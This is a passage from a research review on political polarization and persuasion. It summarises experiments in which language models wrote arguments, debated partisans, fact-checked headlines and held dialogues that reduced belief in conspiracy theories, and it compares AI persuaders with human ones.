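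Unequal movement can also narrow the gap between two sides, as when evidence that the death penalty doesn't deter crime lowered support for it mainly among its supporters. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion among five scholars, the political scientist John Sides raised the issue of unequal movement about the book, asking whether updating is still parallel if Democrats move two or three times as far as Republicans. A test for backfire cannot show which side moves further, and that matters a great deal to anyone worried about a divided society.

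Coppock limits the claim to persuasive information, meaning facts and arguments that favour a position. It does not cover group cues, which tell people who supports what and can move opposed groups in opposite directions even if they contain no argument. For example, learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support for it among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats.

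Messages outside experiments often mix arguments with cues, and several of the critics doubted that pure arguments are common in politics. One critic, James Druckman, cited experiments in which arguments still mattered when people also received party cues. Sides pointed to surveys showing that the parties have moved apart on many issues, and noted that experimenters force people to read messages they might otherwise avoid. Andrew Little thought this divergence was consistent with the experimental results, because the parties may move apart when their supporters see different information.

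The critics largely accepted that backlash is rare, but they did not accept that this disproves motivated reasoning. According to Little, wanting a particular conclusion may weaken the effect of unwelcome information without reversing it, which would help explain why opposed groups fail to converge. Druckman added that the experiments neither measured people's motives nor tried to change them. Diana Mutz questioned whether parallel updating offers any hope of consensus, since it leaves the two sides as far apart as before.

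### Arguments against the beliefs people hold most deeply

A more serious objection to these experiments is that polarization might occur only when an argument threatens something people care deeply about, and few people feel that way about the minimum wage or a flat tax. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who brought motivated reasoning into political science in 2006, thought it required both strong attitudes and heated arguments. Later researchers tried to meet this condition by choosing issues in the news, but an issue can dominate the news without mattering much to a given participant.

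Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked each participant to name a political issue they cared about deeply and state their position on it. GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, turned the answer into a survey question and wrote arguments against the position. The answers covered 66 topics, and no topic accounted for more than a quarter of them. In the second of five experiments, 76% of participants had held their view for more than four years, and their average certainty was 96 out of 100.

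| Date | Participants | Arguments against the participant's position | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2022 | 1,782 | Four single sentences, or two against and two in favour | Four sentences in favour | No change in strength of attitude; certainty fell by 0.9 points in one of four comparisons |
| Oct 2022 | 1,137 | As above, a week after the first survey | Four sentences in favour | No change in strength; certainty fell by up to 0.18 on a 9-point scale |
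| Dec 2022 | 2,000 recruited | A passionate but civil paragraph | Unrelated text | Strength fell by 0.51 on a 7-point scale; no change in certainty |
| Oct 2023 | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph | Unrelated text | Willingness to defend the position rose by 0.19; willingness to bear costs for it rose by 0.18 |
| Oct 2023 | 1,922 | A civil or a hostile paragraph | Unrelated text | Civil: willingness to defend fell by 0.22. Hostile: willingness to bear costs rose by 0.20 |

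Civil arguments did not polarise people in any of the experiments. In the first experiment, participants commented on each argument, and the share of comments that disparaged the argument rose from 9% when all the arguments supported their position to 25% when all of them opposed it. Their attitudes stayed the same or became slightly milder, although such counterarguing is supposed to harden attitudes. In the third experiment, the most politically knowledgeable people softened more than the least knowledgeable, although the theory of motivated reasoning predicts that they should be the hardest to move.

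Any hardening of attitudes was difficult to detect in the first three experiments because most participants were already at the top of the scales. Velez and Liu therefore built two new measures. One measured whether people would defend their position in demanding settings, such as a public interview or a campus speech. The other, called extremity, measured what they would sacrifice to support it, and fewer than 1% of participants reached the maximum.

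They also told the model to write emotionally charged paragraphs that attacked what the person had said. Someone who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". In the fourth experiment, these paragraphs raised scores on both new measures. Velez and Liu compare the increases with the gap between people who know little about politics and people who know a lot. Willingness to defend a position rose by 17% of that gap, and willingness to bear costs rose by 56% of it.

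Only the fifth experiment compared civil and hostile arguments directly, and its results don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that vitriolic arguments were "uniquely polarizing". The hostile paragraph again made people more willing to bear costs, by 0.20 scale points. The civil one produced a non-significant increase of 0.09, and with standard errors of 0.07, the difference between the two could be due to chance. Unlike in the fourth experiment, the hostile paragraph did not make people more willing to defend their position, while the civil one made them less willing. The clearest effect of hostility was therefore to cancel the reduction that a civil argument produced.

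These measures capture how committed people are to a position more than what that position is. A person told to stop expecting handouts may become more willing to campaign for free universities without wanting a more radical policy than before. Velez and Liu also did not measure the distance between opposing groups. They infer polarization from people on all sides becoming more committed, which is plausible but indirect. Because the arguments were about policies, the experiments did not test whether hostility makes people cling to factual errors.

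They suggest, as one possible explanation, that people answer in kind, so an aggressive message provokes an aggressive defence. Guess and Coppock had earlier speculated that evidence might drive people apart where opposing sides routinely insult each other, because people would come to distrust the other side's arguments. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Velez and Liu used GPT-3 in the first two experiments and its successor GPT-3.5 in the other three, and OpenAI has since released several more capable generations. A newer model might write more persuasive civil arguments, but it is harder to guess how it would change the effect of insults. Filters kept slurs out of the texts, so the hostility was milder than much of what people see on social media. Participants also read a fixed text and learned only afterwards that an AI had written it, so they may have been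 reacting to what they took for a rude person. People may shrug off rudeness from a machine more easily, or resent it more.

### Arguing with a chatbot, for or against one's own side

Most people who argue with a chatbot also write replies. Having to defend a position might entrench it, especially in a contest. In classroom research, debates have tended to open students' minds more when teachers had them argue against their own views.

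*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether opposing arguments drive people further apart, using 527 American Republicans and Democrats and the model GPT-5.1. The researchers assigned some participants to argue for their own side of an issue, such as postal voting or oil drilling, and others to play devil's advocate. The chatbot always argued the opposite side. It kept trying to win in the debate version and looked for common ground in the discussion version. For comparison, 58 of the participants wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view.

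Participants who argued for their own side shifted toward the other side's position more than the devil's advocates did (d = 0.20), and more than people who had written an essay for their own side (d = 0.43). They also became less hostile to people who disagreed with them. The gap between how favourably they rated the two camps shrank by 0.27 standard deviations after a discussion and by 0.34 after a debate. The researchers had expected debate to backfire for these participants, but found no significant difference between debate and discussion.

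The likely reason is that people who defended their own view spent a median of about 16 minutes reading a chatbot's case against it. The devil's advocates instead read a fluent case for what they already believed, which may have discouraged them from reconsidering. The format did affect the devil's advocates, whose hostility toward the other camp fell more after a discussion than after a debate (d = 0.26). Using the chatbot reduced that hostility no more than writing an essay alone.

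Arguing with a determined opponent therefore does not always polarize people. The debating chatbot opened with lines such as "No offense, but...", which is combative but much milder than the attacks in the Velez and Liu experiments. The contrast fits the view that insults cause polarization, rather than disagreement itself, although the two teams measured different things.

When Zhu and colleagues invited participants back two weeks later to argue about a new issue, the gap between participants' ratings of the two camps had returned. The second session involved different opponents, so it could not show whether people still felt more kindly toward the first ones. The conversations also did not change opinions on three issues they had not covered.

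In one unfavorable result, people who argued for their own side with the chatbot showed less support for democratic norms afterwards than people who wrote an essay (d = 0.35). But 44% of scores had started at the maximum, so the measure could detect a fall more easily than a rise. All comparisons with the essay group also depend on 58 essay writers. The comparison between people who argued for their own side and those who played devil's advocate used much larger groups. However, about 17% of the devil's advocates didn't argue against the chatbot as instructed, which probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

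### Fact-checkers with a political side

Distrust of the source is one of the better explanations for the remaining backfire effects. If it is right, a chatbot that seems aligned with the other political side should provoke resistance. Users can already choose between chatbots with different reputations, and early evidence suggests that Republicans on X lean toward Grok, which its makers promote as "not woke".

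In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One was instructed to express left-leaning principles and searched outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC. The other was instructed to express right-leaning principles and searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated their trust again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots in random order. In the second, 293 people chose which chatbot to use.

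| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants followed the chatbot's verdict whether it was right or wrong, and its perceived politics made little difference. Trust in false headlines fell by about as much whether participants saw the chatbot as politically distant or close. For true headlines, distance mattered only when the headline favoured the other camp. In the first experiment, a chatbot that participants placed far from themselves still raised their trust in such headlines, but by less than one they placed at a middling distance.

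Nobody in these experiments rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may reflect regression to the mean or a wish to please. Neither easily explains why people trusted true headlines more after one chatbot verdict and less after another. However, the chatbots' mistakes were not random and probably involved the more ambiguous headlines, on which people may have been easier to sway.

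Liberals and conservatives also diverged slightly in the second experiment. Both groups began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. Correct verdicts raised trust in both groups, but liberals ended up somewhat higher. In random pairings of a liberal's rating with a conservative's, the liberal's would be higher more often than lower, by 17 percentage points. He et al. suggest that conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which the chatbots cited, may explain part of the difference.

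## Correction: what debunking conversations with AI achieve

A chatbot's verdict can change how much people trust a headline they have just read. Conspiracy beliefs should be harder to change, because people have often held them for years and can cite a long list of supposed evidence. Many psychologists have also argued that these beliefs meet a need, such as for certainty or control, and that facts therefore do little to weaken them.

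In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested a different reason why earlier rebuttals had failed. People believe different conspiracy theories for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced a particular person. An AI can respond to that evidence directly. The researchers tested this on 2,190 American believers using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and average belief fell by about 20%. Later studies of more recent or more political theories also found that belief fell, by 4 to 13 points.

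### The 2024 experiments

The procedure was essentially the one the same researchers later used in *Just the Facts*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, gave the evidence that had led them to it, and rated the model's one-sentence summary of their belief. The analysis covered only believers who accepted the summary as accurate.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 60% of the believers to a debunking dialogue and the rest to a control dialogue. In the debunking dialogue, the model received the participant's theory, evidence and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to abandon the belief, so its opening message could address that person's reasons. Someone who doubted that fire could bring down a steel tower, for example, would get an answer about steel. The exchange lasted three rounds and took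 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they rated the same sentence again, and the researchers invited people from the first experiment back after ten days and after two months.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the control dialogue (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second experiment, where the wording was different and participants could not paste in text, the difference was 12.3 points. There was no significant return toward the original belief at either follow-up. About a third of participants had dropped out by the two-month survey, at similar rates in both groups. Even if every dropout had gone back to their original belief, the average effect would still be roughly 11 points.

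The debunking conversations also reduced belief in theories that participants had not discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after. Average belief in the theories a participant had believed at the start, excluding the one discussed, fell by 9.4 points after the debunking dialogue and by 3.3 points after the control dialogue. Regression to the mean would explain the fall in the control group. The difference between the groups was still 5.3 points after two months. Theories that rest on the same suspicion of governments may weaken together, even if participants have not become better at judging claims in general.

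Belief in false theories would also fall if the AI made people doubt everything, so the researchers looked at participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and the AI's effect on it differed from its effect on belief in the other theories. But only 1.2% of participants, fewer than 30 people, had named a real conspiracy, and the confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The researchers also hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims the model made in representative conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading.

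In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The corrected data still showed the fall of about 20% and its persistence at two months. The more detailed figures here come from the original publication.

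Other experiments support the central result. Nyhan, who helped report the original backfire effect, and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The result also held under most of the changes Costello and colleagues made to the conversation in *Just the Facts*. It held again when Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) presented the AI as a human expert in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

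### What a 20% fall means for individuals

Very different outcomes can produce the same average. Suppose 100 believers all start at 80 points. If they all drop to 64, the average falls by 20%, but every one of them still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. The average also falls by 20% if 27 believers drop to 40 points and the other 73 drop only to 73 points.

The real results looked more like the second case. In the first experiment, 27.4% of people ended below 50, the midpoint of the scale, after the debunking dialogue, compared with 2.4% after the control dialogue. Nearly three quarters of believers therefore stayed at 50 or above, and the rebuttals moved about a quarter below it. Some of them may have moved only from 55 to 45, so the share who abandoned their theory is probably smaller.

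People who called the theory extremely important to their worldview changed less, and their belief fell by 5.8 points relative to the control group, with a confidence interval that began just above zero. People who trusted AI or public institutions less also changed less, but even for those with minimal trust in AI, the researchers' statistical model estimated falls of about 7 to 14 points. If distrust of the source causes the remaining backfire effects, it would have to be stronger than these participants' distrust of AI, or of a different kind.

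The researchers also put the chatbot on a public website called DebunkBot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 61% of the users in the data became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The website had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 17% was backfire rather than ordinary noise in people's ratings. The most common response, given by 9% of users, was 100 both before and after the conversation. Another 6% answered 0 both times, so they did not believe the theory even before the chatbot tried to debunk it.

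### Newer and more political theories

An AI is well equipped to rebut theories about the moon landings or the assassination of John F. Kennedy, because its training data contain decades of rebuttals. Three later projects chose theories that looked more resistant to correction. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covered theories about the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk within days of each event. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in all three projects, so the projects are not independent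 tests of the 2024 result.

| Theory | Comparison | Fall in belief relative to the comparison, in points | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting of Donald Trump | Chat about cats and dogs | 7.0 | After two months, about a new event only |
| | List of facts | 5.6 | |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk | Chat about cats and dogs | 7.5 | After one month, about a new event and general conspiracy beliefs only |
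| | List of facts | 6.5 | |
| Fraud in the 2020 election | Contradiction without evidence | 4.1 | None reported |
| | Chat about cats and dogs | 4.4 | |
| Antisemitic theories | Chat about working from home | 13.1 | About half of the change remained after a month |
| | Warning without evidence | 9.3 | |

**Unfolding events.** The models' training data ended before the two shootings, so the researchers gave the models a list of confirmed facts, debunked rumours and open questions. Even so, in 34 conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly told people that he had not been killed. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot Trump, and in conversations about that shooting the AI used fewer facts than in those about classic theories and more often urged people to wait for reliable information.

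The list of facts was a demanding comparison because it resembled an ordinary fact-check, with 15 items and citations from news organisations. The conversations still lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list did. These effects are smaller than those of 2024, but the two projects defined a believer differently. In the later project, an AI judged people's written answers, and the researchers included people whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial.

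The follow-ups cannot show whether the effects lasted, because the researchers did not ask about the original theory again. They tested instead whether people had become more sceptical of conspiracy theories about the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Among believers who returned, those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth about this second incident. The Kirk follow-up came after a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack. Belief in general conspiratorial claims was 3.3 points lower, but when the researchers adjusted for who had returned, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

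**Election fraud.** In their first experiment, Hopkins and colleagues compared the tailored rebuttal with an AI that told people they were wrong but was instructed not to use evidence or reasons. The tailored rebuttal lowered people's certainty in their own claim by 4.1 points more. In the second experiment, it lowered certainty by 4.4 points more than an unrelated chat did. In the larger samples the researchers had specified in advance, the effects were only 2.4 and 3.1 points.

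The evidence-free contradiction also gives a clue about demand effects. In the second experiment's pre-specified sample, contradiction alone lowered belief that fraud had changed the election result by 3.3 points, about as much as the tailored rebuttal did (2.8 points). If the AI followed its instructions to give no evidence, evidence cannot explain the 3.3-point drop. Participants may have wanted to please the researchers or simply deferred to the AI. However, only the tailored rebuttal reduced people's certainty in the specific claims they had written themselves, and that effect is harder to attribute to politeness.

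These effects are much smaller than the one in the 2024 study, where belief in election fraud fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group, although both studies used GPT-4 Turbo to write the rebuttals. Chance may account for part of the difference, since the confidence intervals overlap. The participants also differed. Hopkins and colleagues recruited only Republicans, whose average age was 56, before another presidential election. They used Lucid, a company whose participants tend to be less attentive than those in the 2024 experiments. Inattention alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because a supplementary experiment in 2024 also used Lucid and found that belief fell by 11 points across all theories. Results from one paid online panel may not predict the size of the effect in another group of believers.

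Dropouts can also bias the results. In the first election experiment, 15% of those who chatted with the evidence-based AI dropped out, compared with 7% of those who chatted with the one that merely contradicted them. If the most irritated people left, the rebuttal would look more effective than it was. In the second experiment, the drop-out rates were much closer, between 12% and 15%, and the effect was about the same size.

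*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland study, concluded more pessimistically that most people ended with views indistinguishable from those they began with. The two sets of results are compatible, because an average fall of 4 points is small compared with the random variation in one person's answers and could come from a minority who changed their minds.

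Rabb and colleagues expected belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories to be especially hard to change, because the theories are centuries old and tied to prejudice. But belief fell by 13.1 points in conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was close to the 2024 results. The study was published by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism.

One comparison group had an unrelated chat and then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This warning made the purpose of the study obvious without giving any evidence. It lowered belief by about 4 points compared with the unrelated chat, so a wish to please might account for that much of the 13-point effect. It could account for more if several minutes of courteous argument put more pressure on people than a single message does.

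The effect was weaker among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the six theories overall. But Hopkins and colleagues found that among Republicans, the strongest election deniers changed most, and in the Kirk experiment people with higher initial belief also changed somewhat more. These results do not consistently show that strong belief by itself protects people from rebuttals.

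### How long the change lasts

Only the 2024 experiment and the antisemitism experiment included a follow-up on the same theory weeks or months later. In the first, the change in belief did not detectably fade over two months. In the second, about half of the change remained after roughly five weeks, when 896 of the 1,224 participants returned.

The figures from the second study can make the effect look more durable than it probably was. Average belief in the debunked group was 82.3 points before the conversation, 67.4 immediately afterwards and 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the initial fall remained. But belief also drifted downward in the control group over the same weeks, so part of the remaining fall was probably regression to the mean.

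To estimate how much of the change lasted, Rabb and colleagues tested how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up. The result was 0.49, where 1 would mean that all of the change had lasted and 0 that none had. This method is more precise than comparing the groups directly, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment, because people who changed their minds readily may differ from others in ways that also affect their later answers. A direct comparison of the groups still found a significant effect on belief.

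### From beliefs to behaviour

A person who stops believing an antisemitic theory does not necessarily think better of Jews. Across all participants, the debunking dialogue did not change how favourably people rated Jews. Among the 266 who had started with an unfavourable view, the rating rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group, but a month later the direct comparison no longer showed a significant difference for them. The Kirk experiment found no effect on whether participants thought political violence is ever justified, though support was already so low that it could hardly have fallen.

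In the 2024 study, researchers asked participants what they intended to do. After the debunking dialogue, participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with other believers. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly. The researchers also tried to measure behavior by offering participants a petition, written by GPT-4 Turbo, against the theory they had named. But one participant who thought the government was hiding aliens got a petition for greater openness about aliens. Other people who rated the petitions judged that only about half opposed the theory, and the researchers discarded the results.

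In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others. Participants then wrote mock social media posts, which are the closest available substitute for observed behaviour. Debunking had a large positive effect on these posts, but nobody published them, so the exercise could not show what people would tell their friends or followers.

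Outside an experiment, believers must also be willing to start the conversation. Most visitors to DebunkBot left without finishing one. In the data Dollman analysed, 68% of those who gave their politics leaned toward the Democrats, and more people had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Paid surveys reach a broader public, but still only people who have agreed to answer questions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they did not test people active in conspiracy groups or events, who may have friendships and a reputation to lose by changing their minds.

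## Why AI rebuttals persuade: evidence, source or conversation

When a debunking dialogue with an AI lowers belief, the cause could be the evidence, the source, which many people regard as impartial, or the conversation itself, which is polite and lasts several minutes. The evidence seems to matter most. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI that had to persuade people without facts or reasons reduced belief only about a third as much as usual, while no other change made a detectable difference. People's view of the source can also strengthen or weaken a rebuttal, but there is little sign that they change their minds because they defer to machines.

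### Four explanations

AI rebuttals may persuade people because of the arguments they contain. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked may have been mocked often without ever learning that a horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag. Few people know enough to rebut every conspiracy theory, but an AI can offer relevant facts on almost all of them. If this explanation is right, a person with the same facts should persuade just as well.

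People may instead defer to the AI because they assume that machines are accurate and impartial, which psychologists call the machine heuristic. If deference explains the results, the same words should be much less persuasive when people think they came from a human or a biased machine.

The conversation itself might also matter. People can admit doubt to a chatbot without losing face, and they can raise an objection and get an answer. Or long, rapid replies might simply wear them down.

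Finally, some of the change could come from how researchers measure belief. Asking participants to explain their evidence may distort their first rating. The statement they rate also often includes that evidence, so someone who learns that one detail is wrong may rate the statement lower while believing the theory as firmly as before.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello and colleagues tested these explanations by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions, all using GPT-4.

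| Version | What was different | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: the AI tried to persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| No facts | The AI tried to persuade without reasons or evidence | 3.8 |
| Information only | The AI's instructions were to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Disclosed intent | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
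| Debate | Participants expected a debate in which each side would try to persuade the other | 11.9 |
| General statement | The rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants gave the first rating before elaborating on their evidence | 10.3 |

In the version without facts, the researchers told the AI not to use evidence, logic or alternative explanations, but to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of these conversations, it asked participants in its first message to think about other people, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. When a language model rated the transcripts for rapport, there was no difference between this version and the standard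 one.

Participants still had a courteous conversation with an AI that disagreed with them, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points. Some of that fall may not have been due to the AI's attempt to persuade them, since ratings also drop slightly after an unrelated chat. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the standard dialogue.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of facts, because the instruction removed logic, citations and detail along with them, and the AI told stories instead. Some participants may also have found the AI evasive because it kept contradicting them without giving a reason. But the AI's opinion and politeness clearly had little effect by themselves.

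The last two versions in the table count against the measurement explanation. Belief fell at least as much when the rated sentence left out the detail that participants might merely have conceded. The result also stayed the same when participants gave their first rating before explaining their evidence, when the explaining could not yet have distorted it.

The other versions reduced belief by about as much as the standard one, but the experiment could have missed large differences. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. A version that lost a third of its effect could easily have looked unchanged. Across the six altered versions that kept the evidence, belief fell by an average of 0.6 points more than in the standard version, with a confidence interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. Most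 of these changes therefore probably didn't weaken the effect much, although any one of them might have. Disclosed intent is the least certain case, because its interval includes a loss of more than half the effect.

The researchers also had a language model rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which they grouped into five types. Belief fell further when the AI relied more on factual rebuttal (by 4.9 points for each standard deviation increase) or on sources and experts (3.2 points). Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no clear association with the fall. These are correlations, and the AI may have found it easier to cite strong evidence against theories that people were more willing to give up. Still, they are consistent with the randomized comparison.

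### What the exchange adds

In the second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, some participants read a single message from the AI and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full dialogue and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Most of the effect therefore does not require a dialogue, though the back-and-forth probably helps a little.

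The AI tailored each of these messages to answer the reasons one person had given. The experiment shows that people don't need to reply to be persuaded, but it doesn't show that a generic text would work as well. In the experiments on the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk, dialogues lowered belief by about 6 points more than a list of facts that was the same for everyone. That gap is wider than the one between a dialogue and a tailored message, which suggests that tailoring contributes more than the exchange does. But the comparison is loose because the experiments differed in their theories and participants.

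Warmth also seems unnecessary. When the researchers told the AI to inform or to be brief, it cut most of its friendly remarks but kept its evidence, and belief fell by at least as much as usual. In the debate version, expecting a contest did not detectably make the AI less persuasive, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues on political argument.

In the second experiment, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the unrelated chat even among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most. This suggests that conspiracy beliefs are not mainly a way to show membership in a group. If they were, evidence should have had little effect on these participants. People who had often heard counterarguments before changed about as much as people who had not. Those who considered the earlier counterarguments weak changed less, perhaps because they were harder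 to convince of anything, or because they had already heard and rejected the AI's best points.

### Whether it matters that the source is a machine

Costello and colleagues treat the disclosed-intent version as a test of whether the AI has to appear neutral. It is a weak test because the instructions still told participants to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", as did the instructions for the debate version. Other researchers have changed what people believed about the source.

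In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, GPT-4o argued with 955 people over two rounds. The researchers described it to some participants as an AI and to others as an expert. About half the participants had named a conspiracy theory, and the rest had named another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The description made no significant difference to either drop, and it didn't matter whether the AI wrote in a more human style.

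The word "expert" only implied a human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly thought they had talked to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the participants who suspected an AI did not change the result. An expert is also a credible source, so the experiment can't show that credibility is irrelevant. But it suggests that an AI has no special advantage over a knowledgeable human who makes the same points.

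A later experiment found that the chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory more when it was labelled as human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited British and American adults who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and had them discuss a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4. Some participants knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make the human labels believable. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with a human one, and rose by 1 point in a control group that discussed the fire service.

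The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to find a machine more neutral and less threatening than a human. Participants instead rated the supposed human more favorably on both counts. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more wary of AI on health questions, and that opinions of chatbots have worsened since the earlier experiment. Either could explain why the two studies differ, but neither study tested these explanations.

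The size of the human advantage is doubtful. The researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group because they had seen through the deception, but had no reason to remove similar people from the AI group. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, so the remaining human-label group may have been more persuadable. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall among everyone given a human label would have been about 9 points instead of 13, close to the AI group's 7. Even then, the AI label would have offered no advantage, so the result would still not support the theory that people defer to machines.

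A reputation for bias weakens a chatbot's rebuttals. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 argued with 2,144 Americans, each about an economic claim that the participant believed but most academic economists reject, such as that a trade deficit shrinks a country's wealth. Some participants first read that the chatbot's training data leaned toward the other party's sources. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

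Agreement with the claim fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86, or 28% less, after the strongest warning. Among people who had agreed strongly with the claim, 34% completely reversed their view without the warning, compared with 22% with it. Warned participants stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

Every group in this experiment talked to the chatbot about the economic claim, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean. If so, the warning removed more than 28% of the chatbot's real effect. But people still moved, on average, toward the economists' view even when they had reason to think the chatbot was working for the other side. In the experiments with left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers by He and colleagues, a chatbot's perceived politics mattered even less, perhaps because nobody had warned participants about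 it.

People who trusted AI less also changed their beliefs less, a 2024 finding that held up when Costello and colleagues added the data from their second experiment, for a total of 2,594 people. The dialogues lowered belief by an estimated 17.4 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation above average and by 10.7 points among those one standard deviation below. However, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that a model's perceived national origin made no difference.

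### AI compared with human persuaders

If AI rebuttals persuade mainly through evidence, people who could supply as much of it should persuade as well as an AI. Research up to early 2025 seemed to show that they did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Here g is a version of d adjusted for small samples, and a positive value means the AI was more persuasive.

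Chance could not account for about three quarters of the variation between the results behind that average, so AI probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. With only 12 results, the researchers could not identify which settings. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models from 2020 and 2022, to write texts of fewer than 200 words. The studies covered policy opinions, health messages, propaganda and quiz answers, and few of them resembled a debunking dialogue.

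In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI, so its reputation as a machine should not have influenced them, although some may have guessed.

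| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

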